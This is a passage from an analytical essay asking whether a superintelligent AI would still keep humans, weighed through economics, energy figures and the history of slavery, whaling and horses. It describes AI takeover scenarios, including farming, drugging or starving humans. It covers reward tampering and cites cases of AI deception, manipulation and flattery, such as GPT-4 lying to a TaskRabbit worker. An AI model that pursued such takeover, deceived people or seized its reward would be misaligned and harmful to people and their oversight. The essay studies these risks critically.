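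Overall, the use of animals in research seems to have grown. Scientists used an estimated 79.9 million in procedures worldwide in 2015, up from 58.3 million in 2005. Adding animals such as those killed for their tissues brings the 2015 figure to about 192 million. These totals are rough, because only 37 countries supplied usable statistics and a model based on the number of scientific publications filled in another 142. In Canada, which counts its animals, the number rose from about 2 million in 1985 to 3.7 million in 2024, after a peak in 2020, according to Faunalytics' *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?*

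Much of this work is hard to replace because researchers use a living body to find out things they cannot yet predict. A dish of liver cells can show whether a drug poisons liver cells, but not whether the liver turns the drug into something that damages the heart, or whether the drug harms a fetus. Simulating the whole body would require much of the knowledge that the experiment is supposed to provide, and scientists usually have to check a new method against results from real bodies before they trust it. A single laboratory monkey can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but high prices do not remove these obstacles.

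A mouse in a drug trial is itself a substitute, because the company wants to know what the drug will do to humans. Where mice predict this poorly, human cells or a computer model can do better without imitating a mouse. In December 2022, Congress removed the legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for monoclonal antibodies and some other drugs, aiming to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. It started with these antibodies partly because they often act on human targets in ways that animals do not reproduce well. In December 2025, it published draft guidance under which many developers could shorten or skip six-month tests on monkeys.

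In November 2025, the British government published a strategy to end animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026 and tests of botulinum toxin on mice by the end of 2027. It also aims to cut studies of how drugs move through the bodies of dogs and monkeys by at least 35% by 2030.

These plans mainly affect which tests regulators ask for and which methods governments fund. They have less effect on basic research, where new techniques have also created new uses for animals. Researchers had no need for mice with a particular gene switched off until geneticists learned to alter mouse genes. In 2023, nearly half of the about 2.7 million animal procedures in Great Britain were for creating or breeding genetically altered animals, most of them mice.

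### Slavery

People often say that industrialization ended slavery because machines made slaves unnecessary. Ben West, for instance, uses slavery as an example alongside horses in his argument about efficiency and suffering. The timing seems to support this claim, since Britain industrialized first, abolished its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. The historian Eric Williams gave a more careful economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline.

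Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that there was no such decline before 1807. He used trade statistics to argue that the slave colonies were at least as important to British commerce around the time of abolition as a generation earlier, and that Parliament had therefore damaged a thriving business. When Parliament freed the slaves in the 1830s, it paid their owners £20 million in compensation, which suggests that the owners did not want to give them up. Historians still disagree about how far economic change strengthened the abolitionists, which is a separate question from whether slavery had become unprofitable.

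Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman studied the American South in *Time on the Cross* (1974), using plantation records, census returns and slave prices. They found that buying a slave yielded about the same return as other investments, and that slave prices were still rising in the 1850s, when buyers evidently expected slavery to last. They also calculated that slave farms were 35% more efficient than Northern family farms. Critics strongly disputed the 35% figure, partly because it relied on the 1860 census, which covered an unusually good cotton harvest at a time of very high demand. The finding that slavery was profitable has held up much better.

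Machines increased the demand for slaves. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from its seeds and replaced many hours of hand labour. Cleaning had been the bottleneck, so planters could grow far more cotton, and they needed people to plant and pick it. Britain's new spinning mills bought much of the crop. The number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. No mechanical cotton picker worked well enough to sell widely until the 1940s, about eighty years after the Civil War ended American slavery.

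The picker might have ended plantation slavery if the war had not. But owners also used slaves in ironworks, factories and houses, and hired them out, so they could have moved many to different jobs. Forced labour has also survived far better machines than any planter had. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021.

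### When a substitute ends a use

In these cases, a substitute ended the use of a being when it met three conditions:

1. It did the whole job that the being had done for the user.
2. It cost less at the scale the user needed, even after the old method improved.
3. No new use for the being appeared.

Tractors replaced horses on farms, and leisure riding created a new use for only a fraction of the old horse population. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps, but whale oil found a new use in margarine. The cotton gin did only one part of a slave's work and made the rest of that work more valuable.

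The first condition applies well to humans under a superintelligence when they are used for work that machines could also do. A planter with a mechanical picker could have sent slaves to an ironworks, but a superintelligence would have better machines for that job and any later one. Its machines would be a more complete substitute than any in the historical record. The condition may never hold for uses that specifically require humans.

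The second condition probably carries over too, though less automatically. An AI clever enough to build cheap robots could also find cheaper ways to keep people, as Foyn found a cheaper way to kill whales. But whalers didn't have to feed whales, while captive humans need food and air however well the owner manages the farm. That limits how far the cost of keeping them can fall, and the cost of a machine could fall below that limit. Humans are most likely to remain the cheaper option while machines are scarce, as in *AI 2027*.

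The third condition is the hardest to judge. A whaler in 1861 could reasonably have concluded that his trade was finished, because he could not foresee that hydrogenation would make whale oil useful for margarine. A superintelligence would invent far more than the chemists of 1900 did, and some of its inventions might give it a use for human bodies or minds that nobody has thought of. But it would also look for substitutes much faster. Other fats took decades to replace whale oil in margarine, and a superintelligence might find a replacement like that in days.

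A new use also requires that the beings still exist or that somebody can make more of them. Whales survived the slump in whale oil because they fed themselves in an ocean nobody else wanted. Surplus horses needed hay and pasture, and many were slaughtered. An AI that took over the world's farmland would leave humans in the horses' position. But if it had stored human DNA and learned how to grow people from it, it could bring humans back for a use it discovered later, so extinction would not completely rule out a human farm.

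Slavery and whaling also show that exploiting people or animals can end while it is still profitable, if its opponents have enough power. Abolitionists won votes in Parliament, enslaved people rebelled and escaped, and roughly 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War. Freed people could then work for themselves, although often in terrible poverty, so their numbers did not collapse as those of horses did after the tractor arrived. If a superintelligence had taken over, nobody would be strong enough to force it to stop farming humans.

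## Whether human labour would be worth its upkeep

A superintelligence could be better than people at every job and still gain from having people do some of them. The reason is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. People often cite it against the idea that better machines would leave humans with nothing useful to do. Premise 2 alone isn't enough to rebut this argument, because it covers only how good the machines are.

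### Comparative advantage with and without upkeep

A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than another producer would. Suppose that in a day a robot can make 100 circuit boards or 100 cables, and a person can make 1 board or 10 cables. The robot is better at both, but the person has a comparative advantage in cables, because the person gives up only a tenth of a board to make each one and the robot gives up a whole board.

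If the person makes ten cables and swaps them for five boards, she ends the day with five boards instead of one. The AI that owns the robot gives up five boards for the ten cables, whereas making the cables itself would have meant making ten fewer boards. Both gain from the trade, even though the robot is better at both jobs.

In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade cloth for wine, and both countries would survive without the trade, but a worker needs food to survive. Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the arithmetic assumes everyone will continue to exist, and that a horse is not always worth the hay it needs to live. Suppose the food, land and power that keep the worker alive for a day could instead run a robot for a fifth of a day, long enough to make 20 boards. The AI would then gain 20 boards a day by taking those resources,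 compared with five by trading with her.

Let r be the person's output at her best job as a share of what a robot would produce at that job, and let u be the number of robots that her upkeep would run. An AI that can do as it likes keeps her for her work only if

**r ≥ u**

In the example, r is 0.1 and u is 0.2, so her work does not cover her upkeep. This restates premise 3 using robots as the unit. Comparative advantage determines which job she should do, but whether that job is worth her upkeep depends on how much worse she is at it than the robot and how much she uses.

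Now suppose the resources for her upkeep could run only a twentieth of a robot. The AI would gain five boards a day by trading with her and five by taking her resources, but ten by feeding her just enough to live and keeping every cable. So if humans were worth their upkeep, a sufficiently powerful AI might do best by forcing them to work. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Ricardo's model excludes this possibility by assuming that each party owns itself and can refuse to trade. The paper points out that horses never had that choice, and that a dictator who conquered Portugal would still assign its workers to whatever they did best, without necessarily doing them any good.

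Forcing people to work would also require guards and locked doors, which raise u, and could provoke sabotage and sullen work, which lower r. An AI might find that contented workers yield more than prisoners, particularly at skilled jobs. But it would then be treating them well because they yielded more, and would stop if that changed.

### Would people keep well-paid work?

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) gives the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than humans at everything, but thinks most people might still keep good jobs. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 of value an hour, and an AI doctor using a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 an hour in electrical engineering, using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of value. Even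 though the AI is five times better at medicine, the human should therefore see the patient.

This works because computing power is scarce and humans don't run on it. Many technologists reply that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith answers that cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses, so AI will always have something more valuable to do than the jobs where its lead over humans is smallest.

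Smith makes an exception for resources that both humans and AI need. If more energy can always be turned into more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. He thinks this unlikely, partly because chips are hard to make (the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years) and partly because governments would step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he emphasised the exception more and said it could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres may use. An unaligned superintelligence that had taken over would face no such limits, and it could probably get better at making chips.

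In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues that most jobs use up something valuable, which a worse worker can waste. Few people would choose a human surgeon over an AI surgeon with a higher success rate, however cheap the human was. An AI could also finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. In the inequality, r can be below zero, because a technician who contaminates a batch of advanced chips may destroy more value than she adds in a year.

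Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what human labour would be worth once computers could do all of it. In the model, computers eventually do every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. If humans alone did one of these essential jobs, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would hold the economy back. Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage does not imply that computers should leave some of this work to humans, because a large enough trading partner makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative prices.

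In Restrepo's model, a worker is worth at most the computing power that her work saves. Restrepo finds that wages stay above zero and are on average higher than today's, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero. This is a fairly good result for workers, but the model doesn't include farmland, and people and computers never compete for anything that people need to stay alive.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds such a resource. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He writes total output Y as

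**Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1**

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which here is a · Y / L.

Suppose a is 0.6 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, they fall by only about 21%, because land is the only input that hasn't grown. A 26% gain in productivity from better technology would offset that fall. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. But he doesn't expect technology to improve for ever. Growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable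 universe. Once progress slows, each further increase in AI labour lowers wages.

If all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. AI workers remove this floor because they can keep working for wages that would not feed a person. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

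In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Like the savings that Bostrom discusses, that income protects people only while somebody enforces their claims. For an AI that owned everything, a wage below subsistence would mean that r had fallen below u.

Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about what will be scarce. If chips remain the bottleneck, the land and energy that support a person could run little extra AI, so human work would be worth its upkeep. If land and energy are the bottleneck, they could run much more AI, so human work is less likely to be worth it. Chips are a bottleneck now, but a superintelligence could build more chip factories, while the supply of sunlight is fixed.

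### How much machinery would a person's food run?

Nobody knows r and u for machines that don't exist yet, but present figures give a rough idea of u. Yudkowsky says a human body uses about 100 watts, so all of humanity uses about 800 gigawatts.

Crops generally store no more than about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, according to a 2011 comparison of photosynthesis and solar cells by Robert Blankenship and colleagues in *Science*. If half of that energy ends up in parts people can eat, and each square metre receives the ten million joules a day that Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimated, one person needs about 170 square metres of field, a little less than a singles tennis court. Real diets take many times as much land. Solar panels that covered half of the same 170 square metres and converted 20% of the sunlight would produce about 2 kilowatts, twenty times the power in the food.

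Brains, however, compute far more per watt than chips do. The research group Epoch AI reports that an Amazon data centre used by Anthropic has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overhead. The patch of solar panels would therefore run slightly more than one H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. On those figures, using the land to feed a person would yield 8 to 800 times as much computation as covering it with panels. The data centre draws as much power as 11 million human bodies but matches the raw computation of only 700 to 70,000 brains.

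These estimates are very uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. If so, the panels already have a slight advantage. The advantage grows if one counts working hours, since a chip can run all 168 hours of the week, while a person with a full-time job works about 40.

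An employer needs finished work rather than raw computation. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* warns that AI work may not translate well into human workdays, and suggests that its economic value may be better measured in other ways, such as per completed task. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a person's body uses in about nine seconds. A person who takes ten minutes to write the same answer therefore uses about 70 times as much energy as the machine, not counting the energy used to train the machine and to raise the person. This ratio holds only for small requests, because long tasks, on which an AI may work for hours, use far more energy.

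People still need less experience to learn than machines do. A thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while large language models train on trillions. Human hands are also much better than a robot's. But machines are improving quickly while human bodies stay the same. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and it can't continue indefinitely. Barnett argues that AI could outcompete people even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because evolution did not shape people for modern work, and they tire, forget and lose concentration.

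### What ants could do for people

People who expect AI to ignore or kill humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or the outsides of skyscrapers, and they could agree to stay out of kitchens, so the reason isn't that they are too weak to offer anything worth buying.

Ants would be cheap to hire as cleaners. A million ants eat about 2 kilos of food a day, so a colony might accept $5 worth of sugar, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour. Meat ants can strip a small carcass at about 70 grams a day, which is more than the weight of the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. One view is that people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them or promise them payment. An AI could talk to humans, so on this view humans might stay useful to it even if it were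 as far above humans as humans are above ants.

This is a good objection to the usual comparison, because a creature can be useful to a far more powerful one, and even a very dim creature can be worth paying to move out of the way. But the argument relies on ants having abilities that people can't yet build into machines. Nobody can make an ant-sized robot that climbs walls, finds its own food and copies itself. If people could, they would use it to clean the pipes instead of ants, and it wouldn't leave the job to look for food. A superintelligence could build better workers than humans, so being able to talk to humans would do little to raise r.

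Workers who can understand an agreement can also break it. If one in a hundred people an AI hired tried to sabotage its machines, the damage and the cost of preventing sabotage could exceed the value of what all hundred produced.

Honeybees are perhaps a better comparison than ants. They do a job that nobody can yet do as cheaply without them, and beekeepers take their honey without any agreement. Beekeepers also move the hives to crops that need pollinating, replace the honey with sugar syrup and kill queens that lay too few eggs. Being able to talk wouldn't necessarily have got the bees better terms, since slaves could talk to their owners and were still forced to work.

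### People working with AI

Even if humans did every job worse than an AI, they might still improve its work. This was true in chess for a while. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of humans and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The advantage of adding a human disappeared as chess programs improved.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, teams of humans and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Their losses were largest in decision tasks, and they showed some gains in creating things such as text.

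In a more recent example, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Access probably helped so little partly because the doctors didn't know how to use GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) built a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with the AI's and discussed the differences. Doctors using it scored 82 to 85%, against 75% for those with ordinary resources, but the AI alone scored about 90%.

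These experiments used written cases and AI much weaker than a superintelligence. They support Yudkowsky and Soares on collaboration, but they don't refute comparative advantage, which is about giving the human a separate job. *Why I'm worried about job loss* doubts that the present "cyborg era" of people working alongside AI will last, because that assumes most workers have knowledge that AI lacks. The benefit of a person's contribution to a superintelligence would also have to outweigh the time and resources it used to read it. At its speed, waiting for a human to finish a sentence could be the largest part of that.

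### While machines still need hands

For now, AI can't keep running without people. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all the interruptions, but somebody still had to replace the broken parts. The technicians in turn depend on people who run power stations, mine copper and make chips with machines that contain more than 100,000 parts.

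Robots would already be cheap enough for some of this work if they could do it. The Chinese company Unitree priced its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller model at $5,900 in 2025. If a G1 worked 5,000 hours a year for three years, it would cost about a dollar an hour, excluding electricity and repairs. But makers shipped only somewhat more than 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Reliability is a larger obstacle than price. The American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory with over 99% accuracy, and that their forearms broke more often than any other part. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step repair only about 37% of the time, unless it could correct its mistakes.

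AI systems can hire people, so they don't need forced labour to get small physical jobs done. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands and other physical jobs.

Estimates of how long this dependence will last differ by a decade or more. In *AI 2027*, robots replace the well-paid human workers of 2028 within about two years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also expect AI to direct human workers at first, followed by robot factories that can build more robot factories. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is much more sceptical, arguing in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human hands depend on thousands of touch sensors and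 that robots won't match them by learning from videos. In January 2026 he predicted that robot hands in actual use would still be far worse than human hands beyond 2036. But he was forecasting the progress of human engineers, and a superintelligence would probably be quicker.

An AI could well be in charge for some years before it could do without human labour. It might take control with software alone, by breaking into computers and persuading people, while robots need factories, which take time to build. Some people find the idea of such a period incoherent. They argue that an AI capable of subduing humanity should be capable of building better workers first. An AI might reasonably wait until it had such workers, because it would take a large risk by making enemies of technicians it still needed.

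The biophysicist Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, imagines an AI that never reveals it is in charge. It lets people go on building power stations, chip factories and eventually robots, which they are eager to do anyway. They live in safety and comfort, because that keeps them working. Stock doesn't expect AI to turn on humanity, but he sketches how it could. After a century of growing human dependence, it switches everything off without warning, waits while hunger kills nearly everybody, and starts up again with its machines intact.

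Stock also mentions that humans could remain useful after robots replace their labour, as insurance against an unexpected crisis. An AI might keep a small population as backup caretakers, who could restart its machines after a disaster that disabled electronics but not people, such as a severe solar storm. Backups are most valuable when they fail for different reasons from the main system, as humans and computers do.

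Human caretakers would be an awkward backup, though. Without electricity, modern people soon run short of food and water. An AI could instead keep spare robots of several unrelated designs switched off in shielded vaults, where they would need almost no upkeep. Caretakers would also need enough independence to solve unexpected problems, which would make them a danger to an AI they didn't want to restart. If the AI bred and trained them to be perfectly obedient, they might lose the ingenuity it kept them for. Even an AI that accepted these drawbacks would need perhaps thousands of people rather than billions.

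### A chicken takes weeks and a worker takes years

A meat chicken reaches slaughter weight in six or seven weeks, so farmers can respond quickly to demand. A human takes well over a decade to become a useful worker, and longer to become a technician. An AI would therefore have reason to breed people for labour only if it expected to need them at least fifteen years later.

In that time a child eats roughly 10 megawatt-hours of food, enough energy to run an H100 for about nine months. That isn't much energy, and the wait for the child to grow up matters more. If the cost of robot labour halved every two years, it would fall by a factor of about 180 before the child was fifteen. New AI workers need only chips to run on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be running about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human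 speed. To an AI that fast, fifteen years would be like 750 years to a person.

A superintelligence might try to shorten childhood, as breeders have done with chickens. But each generation of selective breeding would take about fifteen years, and even an engineered child would have to grow up before anyone could tell whether the changes had worked.

An AI that needed human labour for a few years could draw on the billions of adults already alive. Many have decades of work ahead of them, and others have already paid to raise them. The AI would have reason to hire them, or to trick or force them into working, but little reason to breed more unless it expected robots to take a very long time to replace them.

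## Whether an AI that wants human approval would need humans

An AI with better workers than humans might still want something from people that a robot could not supply. Approval is the most likely candidate, because companies train chatbots partly on whether people like their answers. An AI that wanted the approval of humans in particular would still have a use for them, however good its machines became. But an AI that learned from approval could end up wanting something related instead, such as smiling faces, words of praise or a high number in a computer's memory, and most of those can exist without people.

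### What training on ratings rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on ratings, people read two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The usual formula for the chance that somebody prefers answer A to answer B is

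**P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))**

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common. The raters don't need to be present for this, because most of the reward comes from the reward model, a program that predicts what they would have liked.

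Training of this kind can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it was praising users' bad ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

A chatbot that flatters people doesn't necessarily want their approval. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever habits led to it, and that a trained system need not care about reward at all. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way such a habit could become a goal. An AI might at first flatter people because this helps it complete its tasks. Reasoning this out each time uses computing power, so further training gradually removes that step, and the AI ends up wanting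 to impress people as an end in itself. They call this account of AI psychology their best-guess speculation.

The AI may also end up wanting something other than what its trainers meant to reward. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human tastes. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, so people like sweetness, which they can now get from sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy. As long as everything sweet contained sugar, nobody could have told a taste for sweetness from a taste for energy. Similarly, in training, a pleased person, a click on the thumbs-up button and a high score nearly always occur together. An AI could want any of the three and behave much the same until it was able to get one without the others.

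### Six ways to get approval

A superintelligence that wanted approval, or something close to it, would have at least six sources to choose from. They run roughly from the most expensive to the cheapest:

| Source of approval | What the AI would have to want | Is anyone sentient kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Free people who are pleased | Approval that people give for their own reasons, knowing what the AI has done | Yes, and they live much as they choose |
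| People manipulated or drugged into approving | Approval from humans, whatever causes it | Yes |
| Humans bred to approve | Approval from anything the AI counts as human | Yes |
| Simulated humans | Approval from a human-like mind, whatever it runs on | Only if the simulations are sentient |
| Images or tokens of approval | The outward signs, such as smiles or words of praise | No |
| Direct control of the reward signal | A high number where the computer records its reward | No |

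Free people can disapprove of what an AI does, which makes their approval harder to get. To please them, the AI has to leave them the land and energy they want and also act in ways they would like if they knew about them.

Deceiving people is often an easier way to get their approval, and even simple systems have learned to do it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, of whom only 2% were easy to manipulate. The chatbots learned to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving normally with the others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a more general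 problem. If an AI pursues a goal while still learning from a person what the goal is, it may get better results by manipulating the person into giving different feedback.

Drugging people would take fewer resources than breeding them at first, since billions of adults already exist. Over centuries, breeding would probably take fewer because the AI could select for small bodies and cheerful temperaments. Children's slow growth, which makes humans poor livestock for labour, matters less here because babies begin to smile at people at about six weeks old.

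If the AI wants only the outward signs of approval, machines could produce far more of them than humans could from the same land. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. Google reported that its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text request, so the same energy could produce 10,000 replies of praise. A person who said "wonderful" every five seconds for sixteen hours would say it slightly more often, about 11,500 times. But solar panels on the land that grew the person's food would supply roughly twenty times the energy in the food, enough for 200,000 replies. Storing a number that stands for praise would take far less energy than writing a reply.

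### Hibbard's happy faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard meant his AI to want the approval of free people. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic emotions, "positively reinforced when we are happy and negatively reinforced when we are unhappy". The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, so that they would not pursue only immediate happiness.

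Hibbard anticipated some ways this could go wrong. He warned against having machines maximise average happiness, because that might reward them for the deaths of unhappy people. If 6 billion of 8 billion people approved of an AI, killing the other 2 billion would raise its approval rating from 75% to 100% without gaining anyone's approval. An AI that wanted as many approving people as possible would have no reason to kill the others unless it needed the room, but it would have a reason to breed more people who approve. Hibbard's own model was a mother who values each of her children. He also thought it risky to make machines want human company, since people might prefer to be left alone.

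Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a book chapter that he circulated in 2006 and published in 2008. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes from the chapter to dispute it. Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiles. If it did, a superintelligence that valued whatever the network classed as a smile could get the most value by "tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces". The AI would seem to work well while it was weak, because pleasing people would then be its only way to get smiles.

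In his *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with a particular algorithm. He wrote that reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. He also argued that anyone who could build a superintelligence could build a recogniser that microscopic drawings would not fool.

Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would know that a drawing is not a face, but that this knowledge would not settle whether the drawing counts as a smile. The smile of somebody with a badly burned face also looks unlike the smiles in the training pictures, and it ought to count. The pictures don't determine which of these unusual cases belongs with the ordinary smiles. An AI that valued the recogniser's output would have no reason to correct it.

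Experiments on image classifiers partly support him. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune (2015) used mutation and selection to produce images that looked to people like static or wavy patterns, but that a leading classifier identified as penguins, starfish and other familiar things with over 99% confidence. Later classifiers are much better, as Hibbard expected, and might well reject a crude smiley face. But the researchers found these images by searching for whatever scored highest, and a superintelligence would search far more thoroughly.

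Hibbard later conceded that his proposal would fail, though for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would modify humans to make it easier to give them "long-term life satisfaction", his phrase for its goal in a later version of the proposal. He still rejected the smiley-face objection but thought his admission had made it moot.

An AI that wanted smiley faces would have no use for humans, but one that altered humans to be easily satisfied would keep them, perhaps in enormous numbers. A recogniser that accepted only real humans would therefore prevent the first failure but not the second, which is much closer to farming.

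### Mink and the approvers of *AI 2027*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a similar example, a fictional chatbot called Mink that is trained to delight users and keep them paying monthly fees. In the simplest version, Mink ends up wanting exactly what its training rewarded, which is delighted users. They think even this would go badly once Mink was powerful enough, because it could produce more delight by drugging people, or by breeding people for the purpose and keeping them in cheap cages.

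They then suppose that training has distorted the preference. With a slight distortion, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners, which are easier to delight than humans. With a larger one, its favourite replies are strings of text that no human would write. Each step down the table takes Mink's goal further from the one its makers intended. Mink no longer needs humans after the first step, so they end up in cages only in the version where training worked best.

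The human-like creatures at the end of *AI 2027* are an example of breeding for approval, but approval is at most a minor concern of Agent-4, the AI whose drives they satisfy. Agent-4's main drives are to do research and to gain knowledge and influence, and it cares about human preferences roughly as much as people care about those of insects. It can keep the creatures because the AIs have the resources of the solar system, much as rich buyers can afford silk.

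Mink would probably keep far more humans than Agent-4 keeps creatures, because Mink mainly wants delight. An AI with many drives might be content with a few offices full of admirers.

### An AI that takes over its reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably bypass the approver. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the AI as a reward.

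The AI's past rewards may have matched either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. Both explanations fit equally well, because the two numbers have always been the same. To find out which is right, the AI can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the paper. From that point, the AI's best plan is to control what the camera sees and permanently prevent any interference.

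The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. The AI forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't begin with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its makers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. The AI has some way of gaining secure control of its reward.
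6. It can defeat humans who try to stop it.

Cohen says the third assumption fails for a program that plays chess. "Winning earns reward" is a much simpler explanation than one involving a planet, a computer and people who could alter the score, so the program would not test the more complicated one. The assumption is more plausible for an AI whose job already requires it to understand cameras and computers. One interviewer suggested showing the AI false numbers during training and telling it that they don't count. Cohen replied that the AI could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button that marks a number as false.

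Designers can also try to make one of the 2022 argument's assumptions fail. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe an agent that is meant to learn, correctly, that nothing it does to the outside world will affect its reward. The agent relies on a human mentor less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof that it loses any incentive to shape the outside world needs a further assumption, which they test by experiment. The 2022 argument is therefore a warning about what ordinary progress would produce, and Cohen presents it that way. It also assumes that the AI aims at reward, which Turner doubts.

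In practice, the magic box might be a person at a keyboard typing a number for how happy they are. An AI that had learned to value the typed number would not need the person or their happiness, as long as it controlled the keyboard.

Cohen and Hutter argue in The Decoder that such an AI would not leave people alone, even though producing a number takes very little energy. The AI could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. With nothing else to spend energy on, it would use any amount to raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. Eventually no energy would be left for people to live on. Cohen's interviewer suggested that the AI could more easily rewrite its own memory than take over the world. Cohen answered that an AI that did only that would expect somebody to switch it off the next day.

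### Human raters are already being replaced

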